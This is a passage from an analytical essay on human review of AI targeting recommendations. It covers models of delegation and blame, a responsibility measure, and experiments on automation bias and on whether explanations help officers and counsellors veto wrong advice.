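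Aghion and Tirole also note that this loss of authority depends on the superior preferring the subordinate's favourite project to no project. For strikes, that assumption is often false. An officer who regards an attack on a clinic as far worse than no attack can refuse every strike until she has seen evidence that rules a clinic out. This works only if the evidence is what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can verify. A dated image of the building or the town's current list of medical sites might qualify, but a score of 87 per cent would not. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets similar conditions for human approval in research. The person must be able to inspect evidence and objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation, or the checkpoint "risks becoming ceremonial".

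Approval by exception has another disadvantage. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision later, but only at some loss to herself. She then steps in only if she would lose more by leaving the decision alone. Suppose that an officer loses the equivalent of 3 points by calling off a strike, perhaps because the aircraft gives away its position, and 2 points if the strike hits the mistaken target. She lets the mistake through, although under approval by consent she could have rejected it without any loss.

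*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) presents a related model in which an employer chooses whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but a person who expects the AI to decide has little reason to find out which option is best. If the employer needs that effort, the employer in the model can do better by letting the person decide, and sometimes by spending less on the AI's reliability or adopting an AI that may be biased. An army is unlikely to make its software less reliable to keep officers alert, but it could expect officers to put less work into their reviews as the software became more reliable.

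### When disagreeing carries a penalty

In the models so far, the officer cares only about the outcome. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds a personal penalty for being wrong after rejecting the machine's advice. Its examples are a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail and a doctor who skips a recommended test. If the decision turns out badly, each has more to explain than a colleague who made the same mistake by following the machine's advice.

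For a recommended strike, let $p$ be the officer's estimate, after she has read the recommendation, of the chance that the building is civilian. A wrong strike costs $c_W$, a wrongful veto costs $c_R$, and $\Delta$ is the extra penalty that she expects for a wrongful veto. She approves if

$$p\le\frac{c_R+\Delta}{c_R+c_W+\Delta}$$

Suppose a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a wrongful veto, so $c_W=9$ and $c_R=1$. Without the penalty, she vetoes whenever the chance that the building is civilian exceeds 10 per cent. With a penalty of 5, she vetoes only above 40 per cent. If her knowledge of the town makes her 30 per cent sure that the building is a clinic, she now approves the strike, even though she has the right to veto it. The expected harm of approving is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a veto.

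McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never makes people less likely to follow the corresponding recommendation, and never improves the results from the designer's point of view. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none, because the penalty distorts decisions more than the machine's information improves them. Without the penalty, this cannot happen in their model, because a person who interprets advice correctly can ignore it when it is useless.

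McLaughlin and Spiess justify the penalty by pointing to audits, malpractice suits and the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. They expect it to be uneven, because some mistakes are easier to see than others. A judge who jails a harmless defendant rarely faces scrutiny, since nobody observes what the defendant would have done. For strikes, the visible mistake may well be the wrongful veto. Rockets may later be fired from a building the officer spared, but investigators often cannot establish what was inside a building she destroyed. The size of the penalty for a real targeting officer is unknown.

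They propose that the software make the recommendation people follow too readily less often, and that it display "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, so that the person can use her own information. If a neutral message carries no penalty, some policy of this kind does at least as well as either the person or the machine alone. They also suggest that a person who already sees the full risk score may be better off without an explicit recommendation. But a high score can also act as a recommendation, so they consider hiding scores in the middle of the range. Hiding them removes information but can still improve decisions. It would not help with the clinic, because its score of 87 per cent is well outside the middle.

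A commander could also reduce the penalty directly by having auditors examine a random sample of all decisions, not only the vetoes that turned out badly. An officer would then have less reason to accept the software's recommendation just to avoid blame.

### Measuring influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for the person's share in what a system does. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If $Y$ is the machine's output and $Z$ is what finally happens, their measure is

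$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)},\qquad H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The person's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. It is 0 if the output fully determines what happens, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help an observer predict what happens.

Suppose the software recommends a strike in half of all cases. The officer vetoes 5 per cent of the recommended strikes and never orders one the software did not recommend. Strikes then occur in 47.5 per cent of cases, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.998 bits. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining entropy is zero if the software recommended no strike and 0.286 bits if it recommended one. The average is 0.143 bits, or about 14 per cent of the outcome entropy. This share would be 4 per cent at a veto rate of 1 per cent,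 and 37 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent.

Now suppose she chooses which 5 per cent to veto at random. The software's output and the final outcome are related as before, so the measure is again 14 per cent. It would still be 14 per cent if she vetoed only correct strikes, because it captures her influence and not whether she was right. It also gives odd results in extreme cases. An officer who always did the opposite of the software's recommendation would score 0, because its output would still predict the outcome perfectly. One who vetoed every strike would have no score, because both entropies would be 0.

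Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who can always override it. The operator and the machine each observe a different property of the object. Douer and Meyer measure the ability of each in $d'$, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. If targets and non-targets are equally common, an unbiased observer with a $d'$ of 1 classifies 69 per cent of objects correctly, and one with a $d'$ of 2 classifies 84 per cent correctly.

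| Machine's ability compared with the operator's | Operator's share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes alike. If they differ sharply, the operator relies less on the machine. With a machine three times as able as the operator, her share of influence rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An officer much more worried about civilian deaths than the developers were would therefore keep more influence, though the developers would judge the decisions somewhat less accurate overall.

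Douer and Meyer assume an ideal operator, who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. Her share in the last two rows is small even though she makes the best use of the available information, so a low score does not prove that an operator is careless. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". That is fair if the demand is meant to give people a large share in the outcome, but someone who wants a safeguard against rare disasters could accept a small share.

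The model also scores a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same, because it leaves out time and assumes the operator always gets to act on her decision. Douer and Meyer worry too that an operator may be held fully legally liable for outcomes she contributed very little to.

An officer's veto can be important even when her share is low. If she rejects only one recommended strike in a thousand, her share is about 0.6 per cent, even if that strike would have hit a hospital. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about public services in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. They trained simple classifiers on a standard set of 506 records of Boston housing, with penalties for decisions that depended on an area's racial make-up or tax rate. Across a wide range of weights on those two penalties, the decisions differed in at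 most 1 per cent of cases. A reviewer who could change only 1 per cent of decisions, about five of them, could therefore replace the policymaker's priorities with her own.

The finding could also mean that these priorities made little difference to the decisions in the first place. Even so, it is a reason to ask which cases a reviewer changes as well as how many. Tschiatschek and colleagues treat such changes as a possible threat to the policymaker's aims, and an army would have the same concern if officers in neighbouring sectors applied different standards to the same kind of building.

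### Measuring judgement, and its price

To measure judgement, an evaluator needs to know which recommendations were wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended strikes are wrong. A quick reviewer spends 20 seconds on each recommendation, close to a figure press accounts have reported from one war, and a careful reviewer spends ten minutes. Both veto 5 per cent of the right strikes, but the quick reviewer vetoes 10 per cent of the wrong ones and the careful reviewer vetoes 80 per cent. All these inputs are invented, including the link between time and accuracy.

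| Review | Wrong strikes vetoed | Right strikes vetoed | Strikes approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Quick | 10 | 45 | 945 | 9.5% | 5.6 hours |
| Careful | 80 | 45 | 875 | 2.3% | 167 hours |

The quick review hardly changes the quality of the strikes that go ahead, although the reviewer vetoes 55 and could point to each one as evidence of oversight. She stops 4.5 right strikes for every wrong one, so whether her review does any good depends on how bad a wrong strike is compared with a wrongful veto. Her review is still worth having if a wrong strike is nine times as bad. If the two are equally bad, it does more harm than approving everything, while the careful review still does more good than harm.

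The quick reviewer vetoes 5.5 per cent of the recommended strikes and the careful one 12.5 per cent. If the software recommends strikes in half of all cases, as before, their scores on Douer and Meyer's measure are about 15 and 27 per cent. A reviewer who vetoed 12.5 per cent of the strikes at random would have the same override rate and score as the careful reviewer. On average, 10 per cent of her approvals would be wrong, the same as with no review.

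The careful review takes about 21 eight-hour shifts, compared with less than one for the quick review. The additional 161 hours prevent 70 more wrong strikes, or one for every 2.3 hours of review. Many people would consider that time worthwhile to prevent an attack on the wrong building. But a commander with one reviewer and a day to act doesn't have enough time for the careful review, and would have to find more reviewers or accept fewer recommendations.

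The commander could also review only some of the recommendations carefully. If 200 get ten minutes each and the other 800 get 20 seconds each, the work takes about 38 hours. If the wrong strikes are spread evenly, this stops 24 of them. It stops 45 if the commander can choose 200 that include half of the wrong strikes, for instance by picking buildings in residential streets or those with old intelligence records.

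## Experiments on whether people overrule machine advice

The formal models assume either that the officer weighs the machine's advice correctly or that she misjudges it in some known way. To find out what people do, researchers give them a task, offer advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it.

The results differ widely. In one experiment, people usually dropped their own judgement when they disagreed with a machine, while in another the machine's labels made no detectable difference. Much of this variation may come from how easily participants could check the advice themselves, though no single experiment tested this directly.

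### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the picture hidden.

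In eight of the nine conditions, an adviser offered an identification after each answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. In the other condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the advice was right. They also varied the adviser's credentials: some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", others that it was still in training.

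Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. Because the advice was right about half the time, it contradicted the first answer in about half of these trials, however skilled the participant was. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They had some reason to doubt themselves, since they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. In the later trials, those who had got all five practice answers right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

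The curve in the title relates switching to an index of how much people knew about AI and had used it. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate it. But the rate counts switches to right and wrong advice alike, so the peak in the middle does not directly measure automation bias. The estimate for the top of the index also probably rests on few people, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

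### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice. The researchers counted switching to wrong advice as automation bias and not switching to right advice as algorithm aversion.

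| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the error was impossible. For example, nobody could follow wrong advice in a trial where the advice was right. The last row comes from a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. About half of the trials had wrong advice, so the rates in the last row are roughly double those in the second. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. On this measure, cadets would fail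 to veto wrong advice about 8 times in 100, and civilians about 18 times.

The 45 per cent figure for rejecting right advice probably overstates the problem. Kahn and colleagues caution that people who do not switch may be confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm. The published total of 516 trials also seems too high for an analysis they describe as limited to cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer. If 236 cadets each faced five easier aircraft, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice each time, about 524 trials would include AI advice of any kind, and only about half of those would be contradictions.

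If the total includes cases of agreement, about 258 of the cadets' trials had right advice, and the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of them, or nearly nine in ten. It is much more likely that in most of these trials the cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, since they scored 77 per cent in practice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often a cadet would veto a sound recommendation.

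The same feature would make the rates for wrong advice too low, because a participant whose first answer was already wrong could not be misled. If practice scores carried over to the timed trials, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for civilians, who scored only 52 per cent in practice. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than in the headline figures.

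### What explains the cadets' advantage

Training could explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but the experiment did not test this. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with AI, and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as an effect of training. However, the experiment included no training, and nobody took the test before and after a course. The two groups also differed in many other ways. The cadets all attended a selective American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men.

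The two groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets after ChatGPT and its rivals had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first argument holds for the aircraft, but the participants were also judging an AI adviser. If knowledge of AI affects how people treat its advice, as Horowitz and Kahn argued, three years of using chatbots could affect it too. Testing a new sample of civilians would have resolved this fairly cheaply.

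The regression also gives the training explanation limited support. Neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for both. These measures do not identify what about the cadets made the difference. It might be military training in making decisions, or the kind of person who applies to West Point. Michael Horowitz himself told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

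The cadets responded more than the civilians to the adviser's credentials. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, while the civilians' rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the difference between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets had no way to know that, and an officer who reads a contractor's description of its software may be no better able to judge its accuracy. Considering test results helps only if the results are reported honestly and apply to the decision at hand.

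### When people can see for themselves

In the aircraft experiments, participants usually had a picture to compare with the advice. The Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, used video instead. In it, 81 trainee officers each played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon protecting soldiers on reconnaissance. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers, and either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

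The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had no labels, and others had boxes and labels like those of an object-recognition system, some of them wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether participants made the right decision.

Easy decisions could explain the null result for the second set of clips, where participants were right about 95 per cent of the time, but not for the first set. If the published estimates for the sharper version of the first set come from an ordinary logit model, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no choices, they imply that participants were right about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera. Participants shot many people they should have spared, so there were many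 mistakes that correct labels could have helped them avoid.

Labels may still have an effect large enough to matter to the people being filmed. In those sharper clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error allows for a change of about ten percentage points in either direction on a decision that was otherwise 50-50.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that their own instructions may explain the result. They told participants at the start that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. They also suggest that people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar machine. The experiment had no group without the warning, which could have separated the two explanations. If the warning was responsible, the result is discouraging for trainers, because a simple caution about errors made people disregard correct labels along with wrong ones.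 The labels also only named objects, such as a rifle, and a system that recommended shooting might have had more influence.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly the opposite result, from a task in which participants could not check the advice. On each trial, a screen flashed eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then decided whether to fire a missile at the place in the image, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

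In the first of two experiments, with 135 people, participants reversed 58 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and in 62 per cent of these disagreements their final decision on whether to kill went against their first identification. They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed with it. Their first identifications were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed, so its random opinions removed most of the accuracy that participants had gained from memory.

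Deferring to the robot could be reasonable. If two observers make unrelated mistakes and disagree, the one who is right more often is more likely to be correct, so a person who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to a more accurate robot. The participants' mistake was to trust the robot without any evidence of its accuracy. They generally rated it as intelligent, and tended to keep the answers they felt surer of. Those who rated it more intelligent reversed more of their decisions.

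An officer can check some of the software's claims herself but not others. If it marks a truck in a clear drone image, she can check the image. If it reports that a phone in the building belongs to a militia commander, she may have nothing to compare the claim with. Her position is then closer to that of Holbrook's participants, who were trying to remember a symbol. The Australian result is therefore a poor guide to how she would treat the phone report, even though its participants were trainee officers and Holbrook's task was not designed to reproduce military procedures.

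Advice can also affect judgements that have no right answer to check against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their choice, at almost the same rate with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21).

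The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen ended up back where they had started. All the cadets heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have happened simply because the cadets were asked again. Even so, their first choices probably did not express settled convictions. This is a further reason to have officers judge first, as in sceptical learning.

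### What officers say they trust

Experienced officers have given their opinions of military AI more often than they have taken part in tests like these. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment to survey officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers rated their trust in a series of invented military AI systems used in a large war, on a five-point scale that Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Each system had nine features, including its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The features varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how much each one affected trust.

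Officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control between people and the machine, a difference of about a third of a step on the original scale. They also trusted shared control more than manual operation, so they did not want as little automation as possible. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Precision made about as much difference as autonomy, with average trust of 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Civilian deaths mattered far more, and trust fell to 0.47 for the systems that caused the most.

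The survey shows that senior officers value human control, but it did not test whether they would exercise it well, because none of them received a recommendation that they could accept or reject. In the West Point study, opinions of AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice, so stated trust may be a poor guide to behaviour in this kind of task. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. He was interested in strategic decisions, but the scenario only described a new military technology and its results, and did not ask officers to use it to make a strategic choice.

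### Consent and exception in older simulators

In all the experiments described so far, nothing happened until the participant made a choice. Under approval by exception, the machine acts unless the operator objects. A 2002 study by Ruff and colleagues compared this with approval by consent, in which the machine waits for the operator's permission. Operators of up to four simulated drones did better with consent than with exception or manual control. A 2004 follow-up found no such difference.

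Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, examined why such results might vary. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Three worked from a text table, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. For the remaining three, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, but first showed a box giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Each operator completed one session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13.

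During the sessions, commanders occasionally cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who missed the message could still destroy the target. Operators with the veto box scored highest on questions about the current situation, since they had less to do, but they hit more cancelled targets than operators with either timeline. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that they had become complacent and let the software fire without checking its targets against the latest orders.

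This is a plausible account of how approval by exception fails, but there is little evidence for it. The 12 operators made only eight such mistakes in total, and the difference between the designs was not statistically significant. Operators with the text table, who fired every weapon themselves, also hit more cancelled targets than those with the timelines, which complacency about automatic firing cannot explain. The design that Cummings and Mitchell considered closest to consent, the one with recommendations, had the worst overall performance in the busy session. Its predictions of busy periods led operators to spend their time asking for delays. It was also an imperfect test of consent, because the software recommended changes to the schedule while the operator still armed and fired the weapons.

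The effect of workload was clearer. Seven of the eight mistakes happened in the busy session. Each operator had about three chances to make a mistake in that session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19 per cent and 4 per cent. The number of decisions an operator faces may therefore matter as much as whether silence counts as approval. Simulators from this period are a weak basis for choosing between the two designs today, but they show how an aid meant to reduce an operator's workload can add to it.

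### What the laboratory leaves out

These experiments can show that changing the advice or the task alters behaviour, but their error rates may not carry over to a war. No participant was in danger or had a superior officer waiting for an answer. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned a little course credit for it. A targeting officer might review hundreds of recommendations a day for weeks, and press accounts from Gaza describe very fast approvals.

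One reason is that the advice in the laboratory is wrong so often. In both aircraft experiments it was wrong about half the time, which gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study. If software in service made 1 wrong recommendation in 100, a person who saw ten recommendations would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no wrong ones, and would need about 2,000 to see 20. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. On that evidence, experiments in which the advice is often wrong may make people look more vigilant than they would be in service.

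Command pressure may also affect whether officers overrule a machine. In the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, an officer who expects extra blame for rejecting good advice will approve strikes she considers too risky. No participant in the aircraft experiments faced such a penalty, so those experiments did not measure its effect. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who followed those procedures would approve the same wrong strikes as one with automation bias, but training her to be more sceptical would not correct the procedures. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory, and such teams could include a commander.

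The effect of danger is harder to predict. An officer whose own base is under rocket fire might accept a doubtful strike because she fears the consequences of a wrongful veto. Or she might distrust an unfamiliar system and rely on her own judgement. Holbrook and colleagues tried to convey the stakes by reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants were less willing to reverse a decision when they had first identified the people in the image as civilians, which suggests that they took the task seriously, but a reminder is much less frightening than real danger.

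Researchers cannot ethically reproduce real danger, but an army could study fatigue and rare errors during an ordinary training exercise. An officer who reviewed 300 recommendations a day for two weeks would see 4,200. If 1 per cent contained deliberate errors, she would have 42 chances to veto correctly, enough to compare her performance between the first and last days and between busy and quiet shifts.

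## Experiments on whether explanations improve the veto

In most of the experiments above, the adviser gave an answer without reasons. A targeting system usually shows the officer some of its reasons. These may help her find the mistake in a bad recommendation, but they may also just reassure her, since a recommendation with six reasons looks like careful work.

An explanation improves the veto if it raises her rejection of wrong advice by more than it raises her rejection of right advice. Let $w$ be the share of wrong recommendations she rejects and $r$ the share of right ones, with the subscript 1 for decisions made with the explanation and 0 for decisions made without it. The explanation passes if

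$$w_1-w_0>r_1-r_0$$

Suppose that without an explanation, an operator rejects 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. An explanation that raises these rates to 60 and 15 per cent improves the veto, because rejections of wrong recommendations rise by 20 points and rejections of right ones by only 5. An explanation that raises them to 60 and 30 per cent does not, because both rates rise by 20 points. The operator has become more suspicious of all recommendations but no better at telling a militia site from a clinic.

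An explanation can also improve her judgement while making her approve more strikes. This happens if she still rejects 40 per cent of wrong recommendations but now rejects only 4 per cent of right ones. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the number of approvals alone whether an explanation helps, and they have to include recommendations they know to be wrong.

Even an explanation that passes the test may not be worth providing. If 50 of 1,000 recommended strikes are wrong, and the explanation raises the veto rate from 40 to 60 per cent for wrong strikes and from 10 to 15 per cent for right ones, reviewers will stop 10 more wrong strikes and about 48 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least about five times as bad as a wrongful veto.

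### A replica of a targeting system

The largest experiment on military users is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated scenarios in which participants assess intelligence that either an AI system or human analysts provide about a target.

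The experiment was designed to test whether people would defer more to the AI, because it seems objective and efficient, or rely more on human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

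According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion to the system and led to more thoughtful evaluations of its recommendations. Shereshevsky goes further and says that more detailed information "eliminated the gap between the groups". A commenter on Schneier on Security describes the additional material as three points of source data, shown with each strike scenario in the second experiment. If so, the experiment tested something closer to showing participants the record behind a recommendation than to showing them a list of feature weights.

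Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise legal and ethical writers who assume that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. He is right that many assert this without evidence, and a result from 2,015 military participants is hard to dismiss. But Holbrook's participants, who could not check the robot's advice, reversed most of their identifications when it disagreed. Both reactions evidently occur, and Shereshevsky asks for research on the conditions that produce each.

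The effect of collateral damage could arise even if people don't distrust machines more when more lives are at stake. Suppose a participant thinks that the system's targets are wrong 15 per cent of the time and the human officers' targets 8 per cent of the time. If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a wrongful veto, she should approve any strike with less than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, so she approves both. If many civilians live nearby and a wrong strike is nine times as bad, her limit drops to 10 per cent. She now approves only the human officers' targets, although her opinion of the system has not changed.

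### Better judgement or more approval

Whether the participants' caution was a mistake depends on whether the recommendations were right. The abstract, Shereshevsky's essay and the university's plan describe experiments that compared sources of information, levels of expected harm and amounts of detail. None mentions recommendations that the researchers deliberately made wrong, and the results they give concern willingness to approve, not accuracy. On this evidence, the experiments show that source data made people more accepting of the system relative to human officers, but not that anyone vetoed better.

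An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the system recommends 100 strikes, of which 20 are wrong, and participants approve 60 of the 100 without source data. They approve 70 when human officers make the same recommendations. This gap disappears in each of the last three rows.

| Result | Right strikes approved (of 80) | Wrong strikes approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
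| Without source data | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| With source data: better judgement | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| With source data: more approval of everything | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| With source data: worse judgement | 52 | 18 | 70 |

Only the row with better judgement passes the test. In the next row, participants reject both right and wrong strikes 10 percentage points less often, so they have only become more willing to strike. In the last row, they approve nearly every wrong strike.

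The content of the source data probably matters a good deal here. Three items that all support a strike give people a reason to approve it, whoever recommends it. In the warehouse example, the date on the old record would make an attentive officer less willing to approve. The replica would suit an experiment that gives half the participants a record with a recent date, gives the other half the same record with an old date, and compares their approval rates.

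The finding of no automation bias should also be interpreted cautiously, because comparing responses to the system with responses to human officers cannot detect deference to both. Someone who approved 95 per cent of the wrong strikes that human officers recommended and 90 per cent of those the system recommended would look averse to algorithms, despite missing most of the system's errors. An experiment can only reveal automation bias if some of the advice is wrong.

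The reader's summary suggests that the source data appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the effect of the data can be estimated only by comparing the two experiments, and any other difference between them could account for part of the apparent effect. It is also unclear whether the gap closed because approval of the system's targets rose or because approval of the human officers' targets fell once participants could see how weak the evidence was.

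According to the same summary, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. Two officers who see the same screen and explanation could therefore decide differently for reasons unrelated to the software. Another commenter asked whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, given press reports that some approvals in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds. That is plausible. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

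### Employment counsellors and a risk score

A civilian experiment comes closer to testing judgement, because the researchers later found out what happened to the people assessed. It ran at a public employment service in a European Union country between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors there must assess each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment, defined as being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. A machine-learning model with 95 inputs gave each person a probability and a rating of low, medium or high risk. The counsellor could keep or replace the rating, and then scored her confidence from 1 to 5.

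According to *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), 77 counsellors at three job centres saw only the rating and probability. Another 79, at three other centres, also saw the six features that had contributed most to the rating, chosen by their Shapley values. A high rating came with six features that raised the risk, a low rating with six that lowered it, and a medium rating with three of each.

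Showing only the reasons for a rating is a weak way to help people find errors. A counsellor who doubted a high rating saw six points in its favour and none against it, even if the model had given weight to both. An officer whose screen listed only the reasons for a strike would have the same problem.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that, on average, explanations slightly raised counsellors' confidence in their final decisions and had a negligible effect on the quality of those decisions. This is a poor result for a safeguard, because reviewers who are more confident but no more accurate have less reason to look again.

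Two later papers looked at which explanations counsellors saw, and found effects that an average could hide. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, used counsellors' final ratings and their overrides of the model to work out which features they treated as strong causes of unemployment. When the explanation listed those features, the counsellors became relatively more confident in their assessments.

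Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias. An explanation of this kind describes the model, for example that being over 56 raised the score. A counsellor can easily read it as a fact about the world, that being over 56 keeps people out of work, and feel that the machine has confirmed her opinion. The overlap should make the machine's agreement less impressive, because it rests on something she had already taken into account. If an officer thinks militia vehicles are decisive and then sees "vehicles" at the top of the list, she learns that the software relied on the same vehicles she did, which gives her no new evidence about the building.

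The 2024 paper examined the opposite case, in which the explanation contradicts what the counsellor believes. This could easily happen, because the model tended to assign a higher risk of long-term unemployment to people with a college education and a lower risk to people who had registered with the service many times. Wan and colleagues found that counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief.

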